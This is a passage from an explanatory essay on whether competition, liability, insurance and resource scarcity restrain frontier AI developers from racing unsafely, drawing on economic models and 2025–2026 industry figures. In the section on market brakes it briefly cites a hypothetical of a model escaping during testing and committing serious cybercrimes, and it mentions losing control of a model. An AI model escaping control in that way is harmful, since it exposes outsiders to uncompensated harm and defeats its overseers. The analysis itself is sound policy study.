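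When testing is poor, similar products can also make firms wait, because each can learn from a rival's release whether its own product is safe. In a modified version of the example, products are unsafe 60% of the time, tests catch only three quarters of the unsafe ones, and a first mover keeps 60% of the market. If one firm goes first, it averages 0.4. Its rival watches, enters only if the product proves safe, and averages 1.6, for a combined 2. If both hold back and rely on their tests, they average about 0.7 each, or 1.4 together. They would make more money together if one went first, but neither does because the first mover would make less than it does by holding back.

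This caution is excessive only by the firms' own standards. Choi and colleagues show that the public is best off when nobody releases early, provided that an unsafe product would do enough harm to society and the two periods count about equally. In that case, waiting costs the firms money but protects everyone else. As the probability that a product is unsafe rises, the firms in the model go from rushing, to this sort of waiting, to a point where neither would release early even if they decided together. The pressure to rush is therefore greatest for products that are only somewhat too risky to release.

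All of this assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but not for a model that helps someone start an epidemic, where waiting to learn from a rival's mistake would protect nobody.

Choi and colleagues also work out how much of the harm a firm without rivals should have to pay for so that it chooses the release date that is best for society. The firm's share of the harm should equal its share of the total benefit from a safe product. If a safe product brings the firm a profit of 10 and consumers a benefit of 30, the firm receives a quarter of the benefit, so it should bear a quarter of the harm. The firm then weighs benefit against harm in the same proportion as society does, so the same release date is best for both.

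Suppose an unsafe product would do 400 of harm, and that there is only one period and no testing. A firm that had to pay 100 if the product proved unsafe would release it when the probability of that was below 1 in 11. Someone who weighed everybody's gains and losses would use the same cutoff. A firm that paid nothing would release any product, while one that had to pay the full 400 would refuse anything riskier than 1 in 41, and so would hold back some products that were worth having.

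With two firms, setting liability at this level aligns the choice they would make together with the public interest, but it does not stop them from racing each other, because each still wants the first mover's share. Choi and colleagues therefore also recommend shrinking the first-mover advantage, for instance through public support for open models, and regulating releases directly where fear of missing out is strong.

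### How shared danger can hold two firms back

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any moment and see each other do it. The level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, called the safety threshold, rises steadily but more slowly than the capability of a firm at full speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold, but once either goes above it, both risk a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink, less steeply, as its rival's capability grows.

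Suppose the threshold rises at half of full speed. A year of research at full speed adds 40% to a firm's own profits and takes 20% off its rival's. If both firms race, each one's profits grow at about 20% a year. If both keep pace with the threshold, they grow at about 10%. Suppose also that the hazard, the yearly rate at which disaster strikes, is the same at any distance above the threshold. The formulas of Fudenberg and Koh then give three regions:

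| Hazard above the threshold | Racing forever | Keeping pace with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | An equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| Between 10% and 20% a year | An equilibrium | An equilibrium |
| Above 20% a year | Not an equilibrium | An equilibrium |

Below 10%, the firms gain more from the extra growth than they lose from the danger, so the two together are better off racing. Above 20%, a leader gains by slowing to the threshold for a while, even if its rival never slows. It gives up 20 of the 40 points of growth it would have had at full speed, but avoids a larger loss from the danger.

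Between the two cutoffs, what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other. Both would earn more by keeping pace with the threshold, and they can sustain this if each holds back as long as the other does and threatens to race forever if the other breaks away. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the hazard stays below the upper cutoff, the firms can sustain permanent restraint from a level start at the threshold if and only if it earns each of them at least as much as a race would. This comparison gives the lower cutoff, 10% in the example. The proof shows that restraint is possible, but not that it will happen. At a hazard of 15%, two firms that each expect the other to race will both race, though both would earn more by holding back. Perpetual racing stops being an equilibrium only above 20%.

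The firms don't need a government to make them slow down, because they share the danger and can do something about it. If the leader slows down, its rival catches up and then has the same reason to stop, since a disaster would ruin it too. The leader can therefore stay in business even though it has lost its lead.

With better safety research, firms give up less growth when they hold back. If the threshold rose at 90% of full speed instead of half, firms could keep pace with it and lose very little growth, and the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 4%. Firms already far above the threshold still race, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

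The restraint may still come much too late for everyone else. At a hazard of 9% a year, the firms in the example would choose to race even if they could make a binding agreement, and ten years of racing would carry about a 59% chance of disaster. The firms count only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that the firms would hold back sooner if they also counted some of society's losses.

Hidden progress weakens the restraint. Developers use models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of an advance only months later. A firm that secretly breaks away can gain a lead before the other responds, and it keeps that lead even if the other then races. In the middle region, restraint can last only if the delay is short enough. If the firms in the example discount future profits at 25% a year, the delay can be at most about eight months at a hazard of 11%, and about four years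 at 15%. Below the lower cutoff, restraint fails even if progress is fully visible, and above the upper one it can last whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on progress before release.

Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that a race becomes more dangerous when the teams know one another's capabilities. Their teams choose a safety level once, so they can use this information only to decide how little care to take. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use it to catch a rival that breaks away, and the prospect of being caught deters firms from doing so.

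### How many developers can the market hold?

Some economists and lawyers expect the number of leading developers to shrink on its own because AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Railways were the classic example, since building a second track beside the first mostly wastes money. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has similar features. Training a model is expensive but answering a question is cheap, so the average cost falls as a firm serves more people. Users also supply data that improves the model, which attracts more users. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, whose work Choi and colleagues use to justify the first-mover advantage in their analysis, add that a developer with the best internal models can use them to build the next ones faster. They also argue that rising training costs reduce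 the number of firms a market of a given size can support.

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply that training costs should be compared with sales. OpenAI spent about $100 million on training GPT-4 and perhaps $1 billion on GPT-5, but it expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. A model that is nearly as good also costs far less to train a few months later. DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million on training V3, which was much better than GPT-4, though critics point out that this figure excludes the cost of earlier research. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months, and they argue that railways would not have been much of a monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast.

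They argue that users' data now matters little, because developers improve their models mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Well-designed problems are therefore more useful than a large stock of conversations. Customers' tastes also differ, so someone may prefer Claude for programming and ChatGPT for mathematics, and pay for both.

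The comparison with sales is less reassuring than it looks, because a developer has to pay for much more than one successful training run. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more in 2025 on training models than on running them for customers. Cheap imitation also doesn't rebut Korinek and Vipra's point about research, since a developer whose own models speed up its work can pull ahead without gaining users. A model six months behind may be good enough for office work but still be worth nothing in a race where the first firm to reach AGI takes everything.

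So far, though, new firms have managed to enter the market. In 2017 Google had the best research, plenty of money and enormous data centres, but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it, as Goldstein and Salib observe. Truth on the Market's *Don’t Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* (2026), which opposes early antitrust action against AI companies, names eight rivals and puts OpenAI ahead among consumers and Anthropic apparently ahead among businesses. Some of the eight compete mainly in applications or cloud services and do not train the strongest models. Goldstein and Salib count roughly four firms at the frontier.

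No firm dominates that smaller group. By Epoch AI's figures, even OpenAI held only about 28% of the five developers' combined compute at the end of 2025. Compute is only a rough stand-in for market share, but revenue also suggests a close contest. By March 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $25 billion a year, and Anthropic was narrowing the gap. Staying at the front is still expensive. In February 2026 alone, OpenAI raised $110 billion and Anthropic $30 billion.

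The models have conflicting implications for an industry like this, with a few firms at the front and many close behind. In Choi and colleagues' model, quick imitation gives firms less reason to rush. But easy entry also means more competitors, which leads firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model to spend less on safety. Nobody knows whether four or five leading developers is above or below the critical size, because that depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much harm it would do.

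### What happens after a firm holds back

The models' results differ mostly because of their assumptions about how a rival responds to restraint. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms divide their resources once and for all. Unless a firm can commit itself in advance, its caution makes it fall behind without changing what the others do, and it falls further behind when it has more rivals. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm that waits may lose customers, but it may also learn from its rival's release and avoid an expensive failure. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms see each other slow down and can slow down in return, so a shared danger can restrain them.

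The number of developers still matters when they can respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms that must stay in step, and each additional developer is one more that could break away unnoticed. But two developers that hide their progress could be more dangerous than four that reveal it. Judging the actual industry would require knowing how quickly developers learn what their rivals are building, and whether they then slow down or speed up.

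## Do customers, courts and insurers make it pay to be safe?

Choi and colleagues assumed how much of the harm from an unsafe product its maker would pay for. In practice, the amount depends on whether customers leave, whether victims win in court and what insurers charge. People who trust competition to restrain AI developers expect these pressures to make carelessness unprofitable.

### Four brakes on carelessness

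Customers give developers the most direct incentive to be safe. If buyers can tell which products are safer, they pay less for the others or stop buying them. A model that invents facts is both a worse product and a riskier one, so a developer that fixed this fault would win business from banks and other firms for which mistakes are expensive. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurer, therefore expects competition to make developers invest plenty in preventing faults that customers notice.

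Reputation also gives firms a reason to avoid faults that buyers discover only later, as the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained in 1981. A firm known for quality can charge more than its costs, and it loses that extra income if customers catch it cheating. Suppose a developer could save 30 by secretly skipping safety tests, and its reputation brings in an extra 5 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, that income is worth 50 today, so the developer runs the tests. If rivals drive the extra income down to 2 a year, the reputation is worth only 20, and skipping the tests is more profitable. Skipping them is also more profitable if the extra income stays at 5 a year but the developer expects it to end after two years, because it is then worth less than 9.

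In economic models that Trout reviews, reputation likewise disciplines firms less when there are more of them or when their products are more alike. Competition lets customers switch to another firm, but it can also leave a careless firm with less to lose.

Courts matter most to people who never bought the product, because a successful lawsuit makes the firm pay for their loss. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites studies which found that the harm litigation does to a company's reputation deters it more than the damages do.

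Insurers take on a firm's risk of a large loss in exchange for a regular premium. They can inspect firms' work, charge careful firms less and refuse to cover the worst. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and bases its premiums partly on what it finds.

| | Harm to customers | Harm to outsiders | Catastrophe that destroys the firms |
|---|---|---|---|
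| Customers leave | Works if buyers can see the fault | Works only if buyers care about strangers | Too late |
| The firm loses its good name | Works if the name is worth more than the savings | Works if the public learns who was responsible | Too late |
| Courts award damages | Works alongside refunds and lost sales | The main brake, up to what the firm can pay | Too late, or far more than the firm can pay |
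| Insurers price and inspect | Works for ordinary losses, if policies cover AI | Works up to the policy limit | No insurer could pay |

The market's pressure on developers to prevent an accident depends on how large the accident is as well as who suffers it. Trout finds this pressure weakest for rare accidents that cost outsiders more than $100 million, such as a model escaping during testing and committing a series of serious cybercrimes.

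### Frazier's case for more developers

In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI programme at the University of Texas law school, argues that AI will be safer if more companies compete to build it. He starts with the American telegraph. Western Union absorbed its rivals and then neglected its network. In the 1880s it charged 38 cents to send ten words, while twenty words cost 25 cents in England. Regulators mostly failed to restore competition, and customers got a real alternative only when a new technology arrived.

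Rules can also protect established firms. Frazier blames long clinical trials and slow reviews for keeping new companies out of drug development. He thinks regulators tend to weigh a new product's risks more heavily than the familiar risks of going without it, so they can delay products that are safer than existing ones. He fears that vague rules for AI would likewise make developers stick to familiar methods when new ones might be safer.

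Frazier says competition rewards safety only if buyers know how risky each model is. He thinks buyers are becoming better informed, because researchers publish tests of models and a Californian law makes developers disclose safety information. Company boards and insurers also have reasons to ask about a model's risks before a firm adopts it. If two models are about equally capable, buyers should then prefer the safer one. Frazier suggests that this may make companies slower to adopt Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, than some versions of ChatGPT.

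Buyers also need a range of models that differ in safety, price and ability. Frazier thinks this condition is far from met, because OpenAI has about 60% of the consumer market. He does not expect the market to fix this on its own, so he wants governments to take three steps that a strict believer in laissez-faire would oppose: open up public data, support shared research on problems such as training and alignment (making models do what people intend), and build public computing centres for researchers and start-ups.

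Frazier concedes that having more developers may make the worst outcomes more likely, including losing control of a model or having one stolen. He accepts this risk because he thinks a concentrated industry is certain to bring stagnation and regulatory capture, while new technology only might cause harm. He also thinks an industry with many developers can correct its mistakes.

An unlikely harm can be worse than a certain one, however. A 1% chance of losing 10,000 is worse than a sure loss of 10. Frazier's historical examples are about customers who paid too much or waited too long, the kind of harm competition handles best. A badly run telegraph company could not endanger people everywhere. An industry can correct its mistakes only if it survives them, so his argument is much stronger for faulty products than for the catastrophes he mentions in his concession.

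### Why the brakes may be weaker for AI

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, set out the main doubts about these safety incentives years before Frazier wrote. They accepted that customers, courts and regulators reward safety in most industries, but expected each to do so less well in AI.

Buyers can't judge the safety of a complex model, just as airline passengers can't judge the software that flies the plane. Waiting to see which models cause accidents is a poor plan if an accident might be irreversible. Developers may not know how safe their own models are either, and an overconfident one will spend too little on precautions.

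Much of the harm also falls on people who are not customers. For instance, courts buy software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, but the defendants suffer if it is biased. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, are so diffuse that nobody could trace them to one company. Regulators may understand the technology too poorly to address these harms, and companies can move abroad to avoid regulation. If one developer made a sudden leap in capability, customers and courts might respond too late to prevent harm.

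Askell and colleagues argued that even where companies have effective incentives to be safe, a race weakens those incentives by making speed more valuable. They asked why drug companies, which also want to be first, don't race to the bottom. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulators, courts and customers had made unsafe drugs expensive for their makers. Frazier draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same industry, but both could be right, since strict rules can make medicines safer and also keep new firms out.

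Their argument assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and they acknowledged that firms which arrive later often do better.

Buyers have more information than they did in 2019. California and New York require leading developers to disclose their precautions against the most dangerous misuse. But Ramakrishnan points out that lawsuits discourage openness, because a developer that investigates and reports a danger may give the next plaintiff evidence. This is especially worrying in AI, where developers have most of the expertise.

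Trout narrows the doubts raised in 2019 by arguing that competition leads developers to neglect rare disasters much more than everyday faults. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer said it should have "much more" priority when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions. That fits Trout's argument, but a survey of opinion gives little evidence of what developers spend.

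### When a firm cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the damage it might cause. Ramakrishnan's figures can show how this makes the law less effective. Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets and could cause a catastrophe that does $200 billion of damage. The probability of catastrophe is 2% without precautions, 1% with basic precautions costing $10 million, 0.5% with advanced ones costing $50 million, and 0.1% with comprehensive ones costing $200 million.

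The next table adds the cost of each set of precautions to the damages the developer would pay on average. It assumes strict liability, which means the developer must pay for the harm however careful it was.

| Precautions | Probability of catastrophe | Expected cost if it could pay in full | Expected cost if it can lose only $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
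| Basic | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

A developer that could pay for all the damage would choose the comprehensive precautions, but one that can lose only $5 billion would choose the basic ones, making the catastrophe ten times as likely. Moving from basic to advanced precautions would cost that developer another $40 million and prevent $1 billion of damage on average, but would reduce its own average losses by only $25 million. If the catastrophe happened, its victims would recover at most 2.5% of their losses.

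Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Extra precautions then have another benefit for the developer, because they may persuade a jury that it isn't liable. If advanced precautions were enough to persuade the jury, they would cost the developer $50 million in all, compared with $60 million for basic ones, so it would adopt them. But comprehensive precautions would cost $200 million even if they brought complete immunity. On these figures, a negligence rule would make the developer more careful, but not as careful as the public would want.

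How much this matters depends on the size of the disaster. Trout asked whether developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that a company can insure itself for. In 2025, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Many smaller firms probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to ask their investors for more money. Those two have since raised far more, so a $20 billion bill looks less likely to ruin them. But a catastrophe could cost much more than that. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States.

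The simple calculation also leaves out future profits, which the owners lose if the firm goes bankrupt. Trout describes a model in which the prospect of losing them makes a firm more careful if lawsuits are the main threat to its survival, and less careful if poor profits are. Trout thinks poor profits are the main threat to many AI start-ups, because they lose money and fear falling behind more than they fear a rare disaster.

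A large lawsuit could even make a developer more reckless. While it waits for a judgment that it can't afford, it may take new risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. If they fail, the developer is no worse off, because it was going bankrupt anyway. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer in this position might race even faster towards superhuman AI.

### Lawsuits and insurance in 2026

Most injury suits against AI developers so far concern harm to individuals. Ramakrishnan lists seven filed against OpenAI on one day in November 2025, and others alleging that a chatbot contributed to a suicide or a killing. In January 2026, Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, and Google agreed to settle five cases over harm to teenagers.

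Such suits can also reveal internal decisions. Several complaints allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week to launch a model a day before Google's. Even unproven, these allegations can give customers and regulators something to investigate.

Developers have also had to pay outsiders. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. The settlement is large for a court case but very small compared with the $567 billion the company may spend on compute.

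In August 2026, insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude AI risks, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through the policies that protect businesses against claims for injuries and professional mistakes, and that most clients had not checked their cover.

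*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) explains that insurers and customers may end up in a dispute when a policy doesn't mention AI. Courts usually read unclear wording in the customer's favour, which gives insurers a reason to exclude AI explicitly. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) argues that the American government should help build a proper market for AI insurance because cover would speed up the use of AI.

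When an insurer excludes AI losses from a policy, the business bears them itself, which gives it a reason to choose a safe model. But then no insurer inspects the model or rewards its developer for improving it. Even before AI exclusions, insurers offered little cover for the largest disasters. Trout found that existing policies almost always exclude critical infrastructure failures and nuclear harm, and that their limits are far too low for a catastrophe.

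### A race to the top

The "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for depends on a leading developer showing that it can be careful and still succeed. Its rivals would then come under pressure from customers, regulators and their own recruits to be careful too.

There is some evidence that competition pushes developers to make their models safer. Developers hurry to fix models that customers find untrustworthy, and once one developer has a fix, the others need one too. Anthropic also cites its safety framework, a published policy on how it will test for and handle dangerous capabilities, because other developers later published their own. But Meta took 17 months to do so, and publishing a policy doesn't show that a developer takes fewer risks.

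The harder problem is that a race to the top can do a lot of good and still leave the public exposed to the least careful developer if it doesn't join in. Suppose that each of four developers has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and a fifth has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is about 12%. If the four cut their risk to 0.5% each and the fifth changes nothing, the chance falls to about 7%. If the four became perfectly safe, it would still be 5%.

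The least careful firm can also stay in business as long as some customers value speed or price more than safety. Frazier suggests that buyers avoid Grok, but its maker is still competing. Anthropic does more than set an example for other firms. By late November 2026, it was asking for mandatory checks on AI and had delayed training its next model, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026).

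### Compulsory insurance and shared liability

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to insure against damage it would never have to pay for, so the law would have to require it to. Suppose the developer with $5 billion had to buy extra cover, and the insurer charged exactly the average loss, with a discount for better precautions. With $2 billion of cover, basic precautions would still be the cheapest choice, at $80 million compared with $85 million for advanced ones. With $20 billion of cover, advanced precautions would be cheapest, at $175 million. Comprehensive precautions would be cheapest only if the developer and its insurer together stood to lose more than $37.5 billion. No insurer offers that much cover, so the price of insurance alone wouldn't lead the developer to choose them. The insurer would also have to inspect the developer and insist on precautions.

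Insurers will reward safety only under certain conditions. Trout expects little from a rule requiring many firms to each buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of accidents. Insurers could exclude catastrophes, and the largest developers could buy the policy from insurers they own. Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover each against specified catastrophes, which the policy could not exclude. A developer could not use an insurer it owns.

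Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to provide cover above about $500 million. Trout therefore wants the government to encourage developers to set up a joint insurer, and to threaten to make the insurance industry form a pool if the developers don't. A joint insurer would have good reason to pay for safety research, because it would cover all the developers and gain from any improvement, whichever developer used it.

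Trout and Ramakrishnan disagree about which liability rule should accompany the insurance. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a firm by the usual practice in its industry. A single insurer for the whole industry could then save money by keeping that standard low, so Trout prefers strict liability. Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability gives a firm facing bankruptcy no credit for being careful. This objection is weaker if the insurance covers most of the damage, but it would not cover most of a $200 billion catastrophe.

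Friedman's proposal targets the least careful firm more directly. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other developers would have to pay the rest, which is $195 billion in the example. Each would then have a financial reason to watch its rivals, share safety tools with them and press a reckless one to change.

Friedman sets several conditions. Courts must be willing to hold developers liable, or there is no liability to share. The firm that caused the harm should normally use up its own money first, since otherwise it could take risks with its rivals' money. Riskier firms should owe more, so that each firm still gains by being careful.

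The last condition is hard to meet. Friedman suggests estimating a firm's risk from its compute, the size of its models and its revenue from AI, but these mostly measure how big the firm is. A large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one, and it would not reduce its share by spending more on safety. After a disaster on the scale of the pandemic, even all the developers together could well be unable to pay the damages.

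## Does the contest for chips, power and capital check itself?

Courts and insurers mostly make a developer pay after something has gone wrong. A developer has to pay for chips, electricity and capital beforehand, and all three are scarce. People who trust markets therefore have another reason to think the race will slow before it gets out of control.

### How scarcity slows a buyer

When developers want more chips than factories can make, the price rises until some buyers drop out or buy fewer. Economists call this price rationing, and it can slow developers down without anyone ordering them to. Suppose a developer expects each new chip to earn $40,000. It buys at $30,000, but if rivals bid the price up to $45,000, it does better to stop buying or to get more work out of the chips it has.

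Chip buyers can economise a great deal when they must. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that DeepSeek trained its cheap V3 model while American export controls limited its access to the best chips. Export controls caused that shortage, but high prices give buyers the same reason to economise.

High prices also draw in new supply, though chip factories and power stations take years to build. A shortage can therefore slow developers for a while, but the high prices it causes can fund the equipment that lets them speed up again. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that the company had been "supply constrained" even while it was expanding, according to The Decoder's *Big Tech commits at least $610 billion to AI*.

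Finally, a firm that spends more than it earns has to borrow or sell shares, and investors may refuse to fund it. In a contest, the firm and its investors have to consider whether the next chip will earn more than it costs, as they would for an ordinary product, and also what happens if a rival buys it instead.

### What rivals will spend on a prize

The economist Gordon Tullock devised the standard model of such a contest. Each rival's chance of winning is its share of the rivals' total spending, and it bears its own spending whether or not it wins. *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) analyses a general version. In the simplest case, n equal rivals for a prize worth V each spend (n − 1)V/n². Three firms competing for $90 billion therefore spend $20 billion each, or $60 billion in all. Each firm's one-in-three chance of winning is worth $30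 billion, so its average gain is $10 billion.

No firm gains by being the only one to change its spending. If one firm cut its spending to $10 billion, its chance of winning would fall to one in five, worth $18 billion, and it would come out only $8 billion ahead. If it spent $30 billion instead, it would come out about $8.6 billion ahead. But if all three cut their spending to $10 billion, their chances would stay the same and each would come out $20 billion ahead.

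| Equal rivals for $90 billion | Each spends | All spend together | Each firm's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $22.5 billion | $45 billion | $22.5 billion |
| 3 | $20 billion | $60 billion | $10 billion |
| 5 | $14.4 billion | $72 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 10 | $8.1 billion | $81 billion | $0.9 billion |

As the number of rivals grows, together they spend more of the prize but never all of it, so in that sense the contest does check itself. But the limit depends on the prize the firms expect. If they came to expect $900 billion, together they would spend $600 billion. As in the earlier example of two developers, the firms don't take harm to outsiders into account.

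In this model, a higher chip price doesn't change how much the firms spend, but it reduces the number of chips they get. At $30,000 a chip, $60 billion buys 2 million chips. If the price doubled, the same spending would buy 1 million. Scarcity can therefore slow the physical build-up even in a contest. Making buyers pay for the harm their chips do to outsiders would have the same effect. If that harm came to $30,000 a chip, the firms would again buy 1 million chips instead of 2 million.

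Rivals can still spend more in total than the prize is worth in money. Under Dickson and colleagues' formula, three firms do so if each values the prize at more than one and a half times its monetary worth. A firm might value it that highly because, for example, its managers want the prestige of winning or it overestimates the market. If all three firms expected the market to be worth $180 billion and it turned out to be worth $90 billion, they would together have spent $120 billion competing for it.

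Fierce rivalry alone is not enough to make competitors spend more than the prize is worth. In *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) proved that even when a small lead in spending can be almost decisive, rivals in equilibrium don't spend more than the prize on average, though they may on a particular occasion because they vary their bids unpredictably. People in laboratory contests often bid more than the equilibrium amount, according to surveys cited in *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests*. Dickson and colleagues expect overspending mainly when the prize is small, since people care less about each extra dollar when they stand to win a lot.

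### Spending in 2025 and 2026

The large technology companies have rapidly increased their spending. Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent $1.1 trillion since 2023, and that observers expected another $745 billion in 2026. The same outlet put their 2025 total at about $410 billion, so the expected increase was roughly 80%.

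Tullock's formula implies that four equal rivals who spend $745 billion between them expect a prize of almost $1 trillion. This calculation overstates how much of the spending goes towards the contest, because many of the chips serve paying customers.

The companies have also promised to spend far more in later years. By the end of October 2026, the four and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounted for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion. Leases that had not yet begun made up $1.3 trillion of the total, and some run for 30 years. The count also includes commitments unrelated to data centres, such as those for Meta's consumer hardware.

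Some of the most profitable companies in history can no longer pay for their whole AI expansion out of current income. Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning they invest more cash than their operations bring in. In May 2026, analysts still expected Alphabet's free cash flow to stay positive all year, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants’ Cash Reserve Shrinks Amid $725 Billion AI Investment*. By July it was negative, as was Amazon's, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*.

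### Do investors slow the race or hurry it?

Investors have complained. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft lost about $950 billion in market value after announcing their plans for 2026, The Decoder reported. In Fortune (2026), an analyst named Luria summed up shareholders' mood as "you're investing all our money".

The companies spent more anyway. In February, they planned to spend about $650 billion over the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026), and the later estimate was almost $100 billion higher. Another analyst in the Fortune article said the companies were in "a game of leapfrog". A firm that has plenty of income and can still borrow can keep spending when its share price falls.

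Oracle, the first of the big companies to go into negative free cash flow, has been under more pressure. It expects to return to positive free cash flow in 2028, partly by having suppliers provide finance and customers pay in advance, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Oracle therefore needs less money at the start of a project, but the data centres still get built, with suppliers and customers taking on part of the cost and risk.

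OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on outside money, so investors should have more power over them. But those investors may use that power to demand faster development. Both companies are preparing to list their shares at valuations of several trillion dollars, and Mills (2026) points out in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that they need ever better models to justify such prices. They also have to keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which can be cheaper to run.

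Short leads also give developers little time to earn back what they spend on a new model. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in June 2026 that developers recover much of the cost of training a leading model in the first few months after release. He was objecting to government restrictions on who could use new models, and warned that every week of delay was "eating into the narrow window" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

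An example with invented numbers shows how this discourages extra testing. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and earns $600 million a month, after running costs, until a rival releases a better one four months from now. If the developer releases its model now, it earns $2.4 billion and makes a profit. If it spends another month on safety tests first, it earns only $1.8 billion before the rival's release, which doesn't cover the cost of training. As in Gan's model, the developer would lose much less by waiting if its rival waited too.

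Long contracts add to the pressure because the payments fall due whether or not the developer slows down. Meta's lease on Hyperion, a huge data centre in Louisiana, starts in 2029 and runs for four years, with options to extend it to 20. Meta has promised to cover bondholders' losses if it leaves early, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis summarised in 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026). High chip prices give a firm a reason to buy fewer chips, but once it has signed a contract, it has a reason to find profitable uses for them.

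Investors therefore limit how much developers can spend in total, but so far they seem to have sped developers up more than slowed them down. That could change abruptly. Stanciuc cites a warning from Gartner, a research firm, that much of the spending may never pay off. If lenders and shareholders came to agree, developers would have to order fewer chips and train fewer models, unless a government rescued them. Such a cutback would be a crude way to make AI safer, because a developer short of money might cut its safety research before it cut its next product. The chips already in data centres would still work, and the surviving developers could buy them cheaply.

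### Other people's bills and other people's air

The rush for resources also affects people who have nothing to do with the race. Some pay higher prices for things that the developers also buy, and some suffer damage that no one compensates them for.

Memory chips are an example of the first kind of effect. Samsung raised the price of a common 32-gigabyte memory module from $149 in September 2025 to $239 in November, Reuters reported, as data centres competed for supplies. In December, Micron announced it would stop selling memory directly to consumers so it could supply larger customers. This hurts people who need a new laptop, but the price system can handle the shortage. Developers pay the higher price too, chipmakers gain what buyers lose, and the profits encourage chipmakers to build more factories.

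PJM, the largest American electricity market, holds auctions to pay power stations to be available when demand is highest, and households bear part of the cost through their bills. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the 2025–26 auction's $14.7 billion cost. The $9.3 billion covers all data centres, including those that have little to do with AI.

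New demand doesn't have to raise household bills. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found that American states where electricity use grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. A grid costs about the same to maintain however much power flows through it, so selling more power can lower the maintenance cost per unit. Bills rise when demand outgrows the available power stations and cables.

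Higher electricity prices encourage companies to build power stations and everyone to use less electricity. But if a utility builds a new line for one data centre and divides the cost among all its customers, the other customers pay part of the developer's cost. That part is an externality, and a regulator can remove it by making the data centre pay for the whole line.

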